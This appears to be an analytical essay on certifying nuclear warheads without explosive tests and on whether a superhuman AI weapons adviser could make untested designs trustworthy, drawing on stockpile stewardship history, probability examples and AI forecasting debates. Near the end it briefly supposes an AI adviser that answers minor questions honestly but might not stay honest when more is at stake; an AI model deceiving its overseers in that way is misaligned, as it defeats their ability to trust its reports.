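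The W87-1 is therefore new mainly in how it is manufactured. New manufacturing is usually a smaller risk than a new design, but the W84's unexpectedly low yield showed that the risk is real. The W84 still worked, and a W87-1 with enough margin should also work despite a shortfall of that size. Without an explosive test, though, its makers may never learn of the shortfall.

To certify it, Livermore's researchers are running full-system tests without a nuclear explosion and hundreds of smaller tests that check their computer models. They also use data from past nuclear tests and subcritical experiments such as Nimble.

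Livermore is also refurbishing the W80 for a new cruise missile. The laboratory describes the refurbished version, the W80-4, as the first warhead designed for use with a new missile since 1992. In 1987 Livermore argued that a nuclear test was "extremely important" even when an existing warhead went into a new system, because the packaging and the production line would be different. Baker Spring, a critic of the test ban treaty, has quoted this statement against the treaty's supporters.

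Livermore has better tools than it had in 1987, so it may have changed its mind for good reasons. But its incentives have also changed. In 1987 it was defending its right to test, and today it would lose its largest projects if it said they needed an explosive test.

The W93, a planned warhead for the Navy's submarine missiles, is harder to classify. NNSA has said that the warhead's nuclear components will draw on deployed and previously tested designs, and that it will need no explosive test. That description could fit a new warhead made from tested parts or a new design within the tested range. The difference matters a great deal for certification, but the details needed to tell which it is are secret.

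Official reviewers have not called any of these programs unsafe, but GAO found that altered designs add to the uncertainty in NNSA's computer models, which is a reason for caution. Miller warns that the skills needed for major modifications have atrophied, and says designers are raising margins partly so that there would be less to gain from a final nuclear test.

The United States takes 10 to 15 years to field even a refurbished warhead, which Livermore calls a significant risk if a new threat appears. One of the laboratory's plans is to advance the science "required to certify novel systems with confidence". Livermore presents this as future work, which suggests that it does not yet claim to be able to certify any novel system it might design.

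### Britain and France

Britain is developing its next warhead, Astraea, alongside the American W93 and intends to put it into service without a nuclear test. Britain has had no test site of its own for decades and tested its weapons in Nevada, so the American moratorium stopped British tests too. According to the National Research Council, British designers work closely with the American laboratories and build most of the nuclear package themselves. That cooperation may give them more evidence than Britain's own tests could. Because of it, Astraea and the W93 are not independent trials of whether a new warhead can be trusted without a nuclear test.

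France prepared for the end of testing more deliberately. According to a 2008 French defense white paper quoted by the National Research Council, France could not guarantee exact copies of its old warheads without nuclear tests, nor could it prove a new warhead by exploding it. French designers therefore based the next warheads on a "robust warhead" concept, which they had validated in the final test series that began in 1995. France then closed its test site and has since fielded warheads of this type on aircraft and submarines.

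The earlier example of two codes that fit the same tests shows what a country can gain by choosing its last tests well. The codes differed by a term that was zero at every tested point:

y = x² + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

The old tests at x = 1, 2 and 3 could not determine c. Suppose a country expects to need a device at x = 5 one day, and fires one last test at x = 6. The result must be 36 + 60c. If the test gives 66, then c is 0.5, and the country can predict the result at x = 5:

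25 + 24 × 0.5 = 37

It has never tested a device at x = 5, but it now has results above and below that value. The method fails if the missing effect has some other form, which is a good reason to add margin as well, as France did.

French warheads are evidence that a country can use simulation to fill the gaps between tests it planned for that purpose. They are weaker evidence that simulation can replace testing, although they are sometimes cited as proof of this. American designers could not plan such tests because their testing stopped too abruptly.

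### Which untested weapons could be trusted

Experts who disagree about treaties mostly agree on which weapons a country could trust without a test. In the Arms Control Association article, Garwin ranks them roughly as follows, from most to least confidence:

1. A gun-type uranium bomb
2. A first-generation implosion bomb
3. A more advanced implosion bomb
4. A boosted fission weapon
5. A two-stage thermonuclear weapon
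6. A radically new concept, such as the X-ray laser

Garwin was thinking mainly of countries without nuclear weapons when he ranked the first five. He expected that even the established nuclear powers could not develop the sixth under a test ban. He thought they could design new weapons within their existing experience, but would not have full confidence in them.

The National Research Council reached similar conclusions in 2012. It judged that a country with no test experience could have confidence in a simple fission weapon, but not in a modern thermonuclear one. Even Russia and China would probably need several large tests before deploying a new type of strategic weapon outside their experience. Garwin sat on the committee that wrote the council's report, so the two rankings are not independent.

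The committee's tone was more confident than Garwin's. It wrote that a country could "confidently build and deploy" a simple fission weapon without testing, while Garwin had doubted that "real organizations of real people" would trust a stockpile of untested implosion weapons. He may have had a higher standard in mind, since a government that has to certify thousands of warheads can accept less doubt than one that wants to frighten a neighbour.

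The ranking largely follows the number of steps that designers have to get right without being able to test them together. Suppose that their understanding of each such step has a 90% chance of being good enough. With one step, the weapon has a 90% chance of working. With four, and independent errors, the chance is

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

or 66%. If designers know a step well from earlier tests, its chance may be close to 100%, which is why an experienced country can go further down the list than a beginner.

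The clearest case of trusting a nuclear weapon without a test is the bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. It was a gun-type weapon, which used ordinary propellant to bring two pieces of uranium together, and nobody had ever exploded one before. The process was simple, and engineers already understood guns and could check most of the process without a nuclear explosion. The design also used uranium inefficiently, which left plenty of room for error. A test would have used up a large amount of scarce uranium.

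The same project's second design was an implosion bomb that used plutonium. Early attempts at implosion had mangled metal tubes that should have collapsed evenly. The scientists insisted on testing this design, and did so in New Mexico three weeks before Hiroshima. They had the same talent and tools for both bombs, but trusted their calculations only for the first.

A single success proves little statistically. The scientists trusted the gun-type bomb because they understood how it worked and had left it a wide margin. A nuclear weapon can therefore sometimes be trusted without a full test. But the example is little reason to trust an untested thermonuclear weapon, in which one stage has to set off another and a designer cannot check the later steps separately at full scale.

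### Who would gain most from new tests

For the same reason, many American experts expect other countries to gain more than the United States from renewed testing. According to CISAC, the United States conducted 1,030 tests, the Soviet Union 715, China 45 and North Korea six.

As a rough illustration, if uncertainty shrank with the square root of the number of tests, five more tests would reduce China's uncertainty by about 5% and America's by about 0.2%. Real tests are not equally informative, so the true figures could be very different. American designers might learn more from one test of a new concept than from their last 50 tests of familiar ones. But if both countries tested improvements to ordinary warheads, China would probably learn more from each test.

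The United States may also have learned more from each of its tests. In the CISAC article, a former American diplomat recalls visiting the Soviet test site in 1988 and seeing a shaft about three feet wide. American shafts were usually eight to ten feet wide, which left much more room for instruments.

The argument applies less well to very small explosions. The National Research Council thought that tests with a tiny yield would be useful mainly to experienced countries, which know how to interpret them. It singled out Russia, because such tests had been a regular part of Soviet weapons research. A country building its first weapon would learn more from one large explosion, which would show whether the weapon worked. India and Pakistan have built militarily significant arsenals after only a few tests.

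A state can also benefit from another country's tests. The committee warned that a state could receive or steal a tested design and perhaps manufacture it without testing it. It would still have to copy the design accurately, without the experts who knew which details mattered. But it would start with much better evidence that the design worked than a state simulating an original design on a good computer.

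### Objections to the 2012 report

The best-known objections to the National Research Council's report came from outside its committee. Spring (2012) published his criticism in *CTBT* one day after the report appeared. He worked at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, and opposed the test ban treaty.

Spring denied that the committee had settled the technical dispute. He cited a congressional commission on nuclear strategy that had failed to agree about the treaty in 2009. Its sceptical members said that even the best science program could not remove the risks, because fully validating it would probably require tests. Spring also cited David Sharp of Los Alamos, who had warned in 2008 that a very serious problem might not show up in inspections, laboratory experiments or simulations.

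Sharp's warning is correct in principle, and the W80 is an example. The committee answered that the laboratories had found and fixed significant problems since 2002, and that they could keep the stockpile reliable if they had enough money, skilled people and margin. That record is good evidence about the problems stewardship can detect, but it cannot rule out the kind Sharp described.

Some of Spring's other evidence is weaker. He quoted D'Agostino's 2008 statement that he could not absolutely rule out a catastrophic failure as warheads aged. D'Agostino was then trying to persuade Congress to pay for replacement warheads, and nobody can absolutely rule out a failure in any complex machine. Spring also claimed that most experts considered explosive testing more efficient and economical than stewardship, but he cited no survey or study.

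Spring had a stronger argument about new military requirements. He argued that a country that could not test might be unable to build the weapons it later needed, and the committee largely agreed. American scientists had studied several advanced concepts before 1992, and turning any of them into a weapon would have taken several large tests. The committee thought this was probably still true. It wrote that the most plausible technical reason to resume testing would be a need for weapons that the laboratories could not confidently certify from their past tests.

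## What the record implies for untested designs from a superhuman AI

A sufficiently capable AI might seem to let a country trust even weapons that lie outside its test experience. Suppose a country owns a superhuman adviser, meaning an AI system that designs weapons better than any human team but relies on people to build them. Someone who knows about stockpile stewardship might then argue as follows:

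1. The United States trusts its nuclear warheads without exploding any of them.
2. So simulation can replace tests of a complete weapon.
3. A superhuman adviser could simulate a weapon at least as well as the American laboratories can.
4. So the adviser's owner could field its designs untested and skip years of trials.

The United States trusts its warheads without new explosive tests largely because the same designs, or very similar ones, worked in past tests. This record falls far short of showing that simulation can replace tests for a weapon with no test history.

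The adviser would also have to simulate better than the laboratories do, and be right about cases that no test has covered. Livermore still treats certifying novel systems as future work, so an adviser that only matched Livermore would leave its owner with the same problem.

A government without records of past nuclear tests could not make up for them with a better computer. Miller writes that no other country has capabilities like America's, and he gives the American test record much of the credit for the country's strong position.

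The argument also applies to missiles, drones and other conventional weapons. Their owners are free to test them, so the question is whether skipping tests would ever be wise.

### Learning more from old data

People have often been slow to understand data they already had, which is the best reason to expect more from a superhuman AI. Livermore took about 40 years to explain the missing energy in its nuclear tests, and a better physicist might have explained it much sooner. Miller writes that as designers' understanding improved, they needed far fewer tests to develop a new concept, provided that past data reasonably represented the design. A superhuman AI might continue that trend until it needed no tests.

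Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, makes a much bolder claim in *That Alien Message* (2008). He says that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would, by the third frame, be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis.

Yudkowsky supports this with a story about a world where the average IQ is 140. The stars begin to flicker in a pattern that turns out to be a series of pictures from another universe. Scientists receive about four million bits in six weeks, and from a few pictures they eventually work out much of that universe's physics. Yudkowsky argues that even these scientists come nowhere near the theoretical limit on what a mind could learn from the data.

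The limit is indeed generous. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question, and on average it can eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how probable they are. Twenty perfectly chosen answers could therefore pick out one theory from

2²⁰ = 1,048,576

equally likely ones. The records of more than 1,000 nuclear tests contain vastly more than 20 bits.

But Yudkowsky adds that a bit reveals nothing about a quantity to which it is unrelated. This is the difficulty with the two codes in the earlier example, which both matched the old tests at x = 1, 2 and 3. Suppose a reasoner starts out thinking that Code A is four times as likely to be right as Code B, because it is simpler. Bayes' rule says to multiply those odds by how much better Code A predicted the results:

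4/1 × 1/1 = 4/1

Both codes predicted the three results perfectly, so those results do not change the odds, however long they are studied. There is still a 20% chance that a device at x = 5 will give 37 instead of 25.

A superhuman reasoner could start with better odds. It might notice that the extra term in Code B conflicts with established physics, and put the odds at 99 to 1 against Code B. That might often be enough in familiar areas of physics, but the reasoner would have less established physics to rely on in unfamiliar ones.

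In Yudkowsky's story, too, two theories of the flickering stars survive years of scrutiny by brilliant people, and scientists can choose between them only when a second picture arrives ten years later.

*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), an essay by a computational physicist, argues that it could not, because many theories fit a few frames of video equally well. The apple might be falling because the ground pulls on everything with a constant force, or because the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. Two falling apples even look like evidence against Newton's theory, since they do not visibly move towards each other. They do attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times as hard. To measure such a tiny force, Henry Cavendish had to build an apparatus with a heavy ball and a cage to keep out the wind.

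The essay's pictures of an apple and some grass are also computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's, so anyone who deduced either theory from them would have been wrong about the world in the pictures.

One of the commenters who defend Yudkowsky argues that general relativity may be about as simple as Newton's theory when written as basic equations, in which case a superintelligence would have good reason to consider both. This is a reasonable defence, because Yudkowsky says only that the superintelligence would consider relativity, "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis". But a physicist who thinks of the right theory can then test it, while someone who has to field a weapon without a test needs to know that the other theories are wrong, or that the weapon would work even if one of them were right.

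### Designs that are easy to trust

An adviser could aim for the second of these by looking for a design that works under every theory that fits the data, even if it is not the best under any of them. Suppose three theories fit all the old tests, and a weapon needs a performance of at least 100, in arbitrary units.

| Design | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 200 | 140 | 60 | 60 |
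| Moderate | 150 | 120 | 90 | 90 |
| Cautious | 125 | 118 | 110 | 110 |

The ambitious design has the highest average, at 133, but only the cautious one works whichever theory is true, so the owner does not have to find out which theory is right. Human designers do something similar when they add margin, but an AI adviser could compare millions of designs under thousands of theories, including odd ones that no human team would have time to consider.

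The case for untested designs is most convincing when the designs have wide margins. The untested Hiroshima bomb was a simple design with a wide margin, and the laboratories have since raised margins in existing warheads without nuclear tests.

The method still protects only against theories that someone has listed, and nobody had listed the effect that made the W80 fail in the cold. A superhuman adviser would presumably list more, but its owner could not tell whether it had listed enough.

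The cautious design also gives up a lot of performance. A country that wants an overwhelming advantage over its rivals will be drawn to ambitious designs, which most need a test. But it might get a large advantage from ordinary weapons if it could make them cheaply enough. Pimpale (2026) argues along these lines in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, an attacker can add missiles for far less than the defender must spend to stop them. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000, building a great many makes sense. Making interceptors cheaper doesn't require new physics, so cautious designs might be good enough.

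### Ten new elements

A weapon can contain many new elements, all of which have to work. Suppose a design has ten, each with an independent 95% chance of working as the adviser predicts. The chance that all ten work is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

or 60%. To get the whole weapon to 95%, the adviser would have to be about 99.5% sure of each element. With only three new elements at 95% each, the chance is already 86%, so limiting the number of new elements may be easier than perfecting every one of them.

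The elements may not be independent. If only one mistaken assumption could make any of them fail, they will all work or all fail together, and the whole weapon has a 95% chance of working. But ten elements that each work alone may interfere with one another, which would make the 60% too high. Designers traditionally find this out by testing the complete weapon.

### First-trial success rates

Biologists have good data on how often AI-made designs work the first time, because they can test many at once. *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025), from the biotechnology company Chai Discovery, describes an AI model that designs antibodies, which are proteins that stick to a particular target molecule. The model produced up to 20 designs for each of 52 targets. In a single round of laboratory tests, about 16% of the designs stuck to their targets, and half of the targets had at least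 one design that worked. The company, which has a commercial interest in the result, says this was more than 100 times better than earlier computational methods.

A success rate of 16% is excellent for a drug company, because it can make 20 designs, throw away the failures and continue with the best of the rest. The whole round took under two weeks. At that rate, a country that had to commit to one untested design would have a 16% chance that it worked.

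The results also show how failures can cluster. If every design had an independent 16% chance, the chance of at least one success in 20 would be

1 − 0.84²⁰ ≈ 0.97

so nearly all the targets should have had one. Only half did. Some targets may have had fewer than 20 designs, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the model did well on some targets and failed repeatedly on others. Asking for more designs is not much help if they all share the same mistake.

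Success rates for proteins don't apply to weapons. Engineers understand many machines much better than anyone understands proteins, and Miller notes that almost all modern aircraft fly as designed the first time. Their makers still test them extensively. For a new device at the edge of what its designers understand, the most relevant figure may be the forecast for the laser shot that first achieved ignition, which gave it about a 50% chance of success.

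A forecaster can estimate these success rates only by running trials. Chai Discovery knows its rate was 16% because it tested the designs. If an adviser says a weapon it designed has a 95% chance of working, the owner needs a record of how often the adviser's 95% predictions come true, preferably for similar weapons.

### A thousand copies of one mistake

Fielding 1,000 copies of a weapon makes up for a few failures if the copies fail independently. If each copy has a 10% chance of failing, about 900 will work, and the number will almost certainly be between 870 and 930.

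Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance of a shared failure. The average is the same:

0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900

There is a 90% chance that all 1,000 weapons work and a 10% chance that none do, so the number that work is never 900.

The owner could spread the risk by building two different designs.

| Arsenal of 1,000 weapons | Average that work | Chance that none work |
|---|---|---|
| One design, each copy with a separate 10% chance of failing | 900 | Practically zero |
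| One design with a 10% chance of a shared failure | 900 | 10% |
| 500 each of two designs with independent 10% chances of a shared failure | 900 | 1% |
| 500 each of two designs based on the same doubtful theory | 900 | 10% |

The last row describes a risk of relying on a single adviser, which could produce a hundred designs that look different but depend on the same mistaken physics. The rivalry between Livermore and Los Alamos gives the United States some protection against this, which a country that relied on one AI system would not have. Such a country could run two AI systems, but they might share the same mistakes if they had learned from the same data.

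Tests are especially useful against failures shared by the whole stockpile. Each test uses up one weapon in 1,000, and a few well-chosen tests can remove much of the 10% chance that no weapon works.

The United States accepts some risk that its nuclear warheads could fail together, because it thinks resumed testing would do more harm than good. That reason does not apply to an interceptor or a drone. The main reasons to leave such a weapon untested would be to save time and to keep it secret from rivals, who might see a test and start working on a defence.

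Secrecy also means that the owner may not discover a shared failure until a war. During the testing era, according to Miller, the stockpile kept changing and the factories could quickly replace parts that caused trouble. A country that relied entirely on one untested design would have neither safeguard.

### Intelligence and experiments

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects powerful AI to speed up science dramatically. But in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the unpredictability of some systems, the constraints that people and laws impose, and the laws of physics.

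Amodei's example of missing data is particle physics, where physicists have many ingenious theories but cannot choose between them because their accelerators produce so little relevant data. He doubts that a superintelligence would do drastically better, except perhaps by helping to build a bigger accelerator sooner. Weapon designers without nuclear tests are in a similar position, although they have a large stock of old data and can measure many of the underlying processes separately.

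Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around these limits over time, and it might do so by inventing better experiments or instruments. He says people should think of powerful AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs and runs experiments, in answer to the usual complaint that AI in biology can analyse data but not produce any. Even as an optimist, he expects faster and better experiments and does not suggest that a sufficiently clever AI could do without them.

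Commenters on Amodei's essay think he is too cautious. One says AI could devote many times more intellectual labour to a problem than civilisation has devoted to any topic so far, and asks how anyone can be confident that there is no way around a given bottleneck. Another expects advanced robots to speed up experiments at least tenfold. Nobody can rule out either possibility. But faster experiments would weaken the case for skipping tests, because testing would take less time.

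Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more sceptical about the pace of change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it, and argue that the last step is slow wherever safety is at stake. Prospect reports two of their examples. Programs for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, failed when hospitals used them, and unusual situations on the road delayed self-driving cars for years.

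In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, which she wrote with Narayanan, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra summarises the point that developers have to use a system in the real world to find the failures it can learn from. They have to wait for this data, and people may not want to be test subjects. Narayanan told a World Bank audience that AI has finished learning from the internet and now "needs to learn by doing".

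The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, arguing that AI progress has no strict speed limits and that advanced AI would not be slow to spread. It may be right about AI in general. A superhuman system could get practice at writing software very quickly, because it could try its code and correct it within minutes. Getting practice at designing nuclear weapons would be much harder if nobody detonated them.

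Self-driving cars and hospital software also differ from a nuclear warhead, which is a sealed object in fairly controlled conditions. They are better comparisons for drones, missiles and sensors, which have to cope with weather, rough handling and an enemy trying to defeat them. Even extensive trials cannot fully show how such weapons would perform in war, because the enemy may do something new.

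### Advice that nobody can check

If the AI really is better than any human designer, its owner also has to decide whether to rely on a design that nobody on the staff fully understands.

The directors of the weapons laboratories face a milder version of this problem. Miller writes that their annual assessments "are not a proof", and that confidence in the stockpile depends on the credibility of the experts and the integrity of the process. But a director can turn to the rival laboratory's reviewers, whom Miller calls "true peers", while a superhuman adviser would have no human peers to review its work.

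The owner could ask the AI to explain its reasoning in steps that people can follow. This works well in mathematics, where checking a proof is often much easier than finding one. It could also work for verification, which checks that a simulation solves its equations correctly, but checking on paper cannot establish that the equations describe the real device.

Engineers could also build a track record on cheaper problems by having the adviser predict the results of laboratory experiments and counting how often it is right. After 299 correct predictions in a row, they could claim with 95% confidence that it is right at least 99% of the time on problems of that kind. They would still have to judge whether a new weapon is a problem of that kind. They would also have to assume that the adviser will stay honest when more is at stake, which no number of correct answers to minor questions can guarantee.

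Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, who research technology and security, discussed a similar decision with Luisa Rodriguez in an interview recorded in November 2025. Lalwani imagined telling the president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty. She doubted that he would accept this, or be sure enough to attack if he did, because nobody can test such a capability in advance. Winter-Levy called acting on such a claim "a huge gamble".

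A disarming strike requires especially high reliability. An attacker with an independent 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines has only a 60% chance of destroying them all. Winter-Levy says a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. A leader could hardly be confident enough in an untested weapon to order such an attack.

Leaders do not always need that much confidence. A weapon meant to deter an attack may succeed if the enemy thinks it might work. A country that is losing a war may also field an untested design with a 60% chance of working, which a safer country would reject. So Lalwani and Winter-Levy's argument is strongest for a country that is already secure and would risk that security by attacking.

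### Unwritten skill

An adviser that learns from documents may also miss what experts know but never write down. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995) use the history of weapons programs and designers' recollections to argue, in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, that such knowledge is crucial to designing nuclear weapons. They say much of the skill passes from person to person through practice, so it can die out if no new generation learns it. Nuclear weapons would then have been uninvented in a qualified sense, and a country that wanted them again would have to redo some of the inventing. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought a test ban alone could cause some of this loss.

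The stewardship record gives them some support. Miller says some design skills have already atrophied. The W84's designers blamed its low yield on an undocumented manufacturing detail, which an adviser that had read every document about the weapon would not have found.

There are several good replies. Designers needed so much judgment partly because their codes were poor, and they had to know from experience which adjustments to make. As physical models have replaced those adjustments, the work has depended less on such judgment. A country that had lost the skill would still know that nuclear weapons are possible, which the first designers did not. And a superhuman adviser would not need to inherit the old designers' skill if it could develop its own, and it could run more simulated designs in a week than a human designer does in a career.

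This last reply is convincing only where the simulations are right. Human designers acquired their judgment by making predictions and seeing some of them fail in real explosive tests. A system that practised only on simulations would become very good at predicting their results, even where those results were wrong.

Manufacturing skill may be harder to replace than design skill. The adviser can't cast, machine or assemble the parts itself, so factory workers have to. It could watch them through cameras and sensors, and might notice things they do without thinking. But it would have to learn the skill from real parts, by having some made, measuring them and trying again. The owner could choose designs that tolerate sloppy manufacture, though that would again mean giving up some performance.

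### How much time skipping tests would save

Trials are not what takes the time with American nuclear warheads, although the claim that an untested design saves years of trials assumes they are. Fielding a refurbished warhead takes 10 to 15 years without any explosive test, while the B77's second design took about four months with one.

Miller calls the factories' limited capability and capacity "the major bottleneck". He describes the production complex as fragile, expensive and unable to respond quickly to a problem or a new threat. He also blames a drift away from the habits that made the B77 group fast. Even a brilliant design from an AI adviser would have to go through the same factories and approvals.

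Suppose a new weapon takes two years to design, two to test, and six to set up production and build in quantity, a total of ten years. An AI adviser that designs it almost instantly saves two years, and skipping the tests saves two more. But if the country can set up its factories during the tests, skipping the tests saves no time. The risk is that a failed test may force changes to a half-built factory.

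Cost figures lead to a similar conclusion. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of about ten by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics. At the two rocket-launch companies he examined, research and development accounted for 28% to 48% of spending and administration for another 21% or 22%. If AI made both free, the companies would still have to pay the remaining 31% to 51%, so costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, AI would also have to make production and purchased parts much cheaper.

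Pimpale thinks it could, because suppliers have their own research and testing costs. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to determine its orientation, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for development and for tests that show the device is fit for use. This is the clearest case in which skipping tests would save a lot of money, but the buyer would lose the evidence that the device works. Pimpale does not propose skipping them. He expects engineers to leave most of the thinking to AI and keep running the experiments themselves.

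Skipping tests would be more tempting if AI made factories much faster. In the example, if production took six months instead of six years and design took no time, two years of tests would account for most of the two and a half years needed to produce a tested weapon. A country that skipped the tests would have its weapon 80% sooner, so a government in a hurry would be much more tempted to rely on an untested design.

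Winter-Levy thinks the most dangerous periods would come when AI gives one state an advantage faster than its rivals can adapt. But he expects testing, military doctrine and bureaucracy to lag behind even very rapid technical advances, particularly when a mistake could start a nuclear war. An AI adviser could shorten the delay by planning better tests and running many of them in parallel. For a conventional weapon, this would often save most of the time that skipping tests would save, with much less risk that 1,000 weapons would all fail in the same way.
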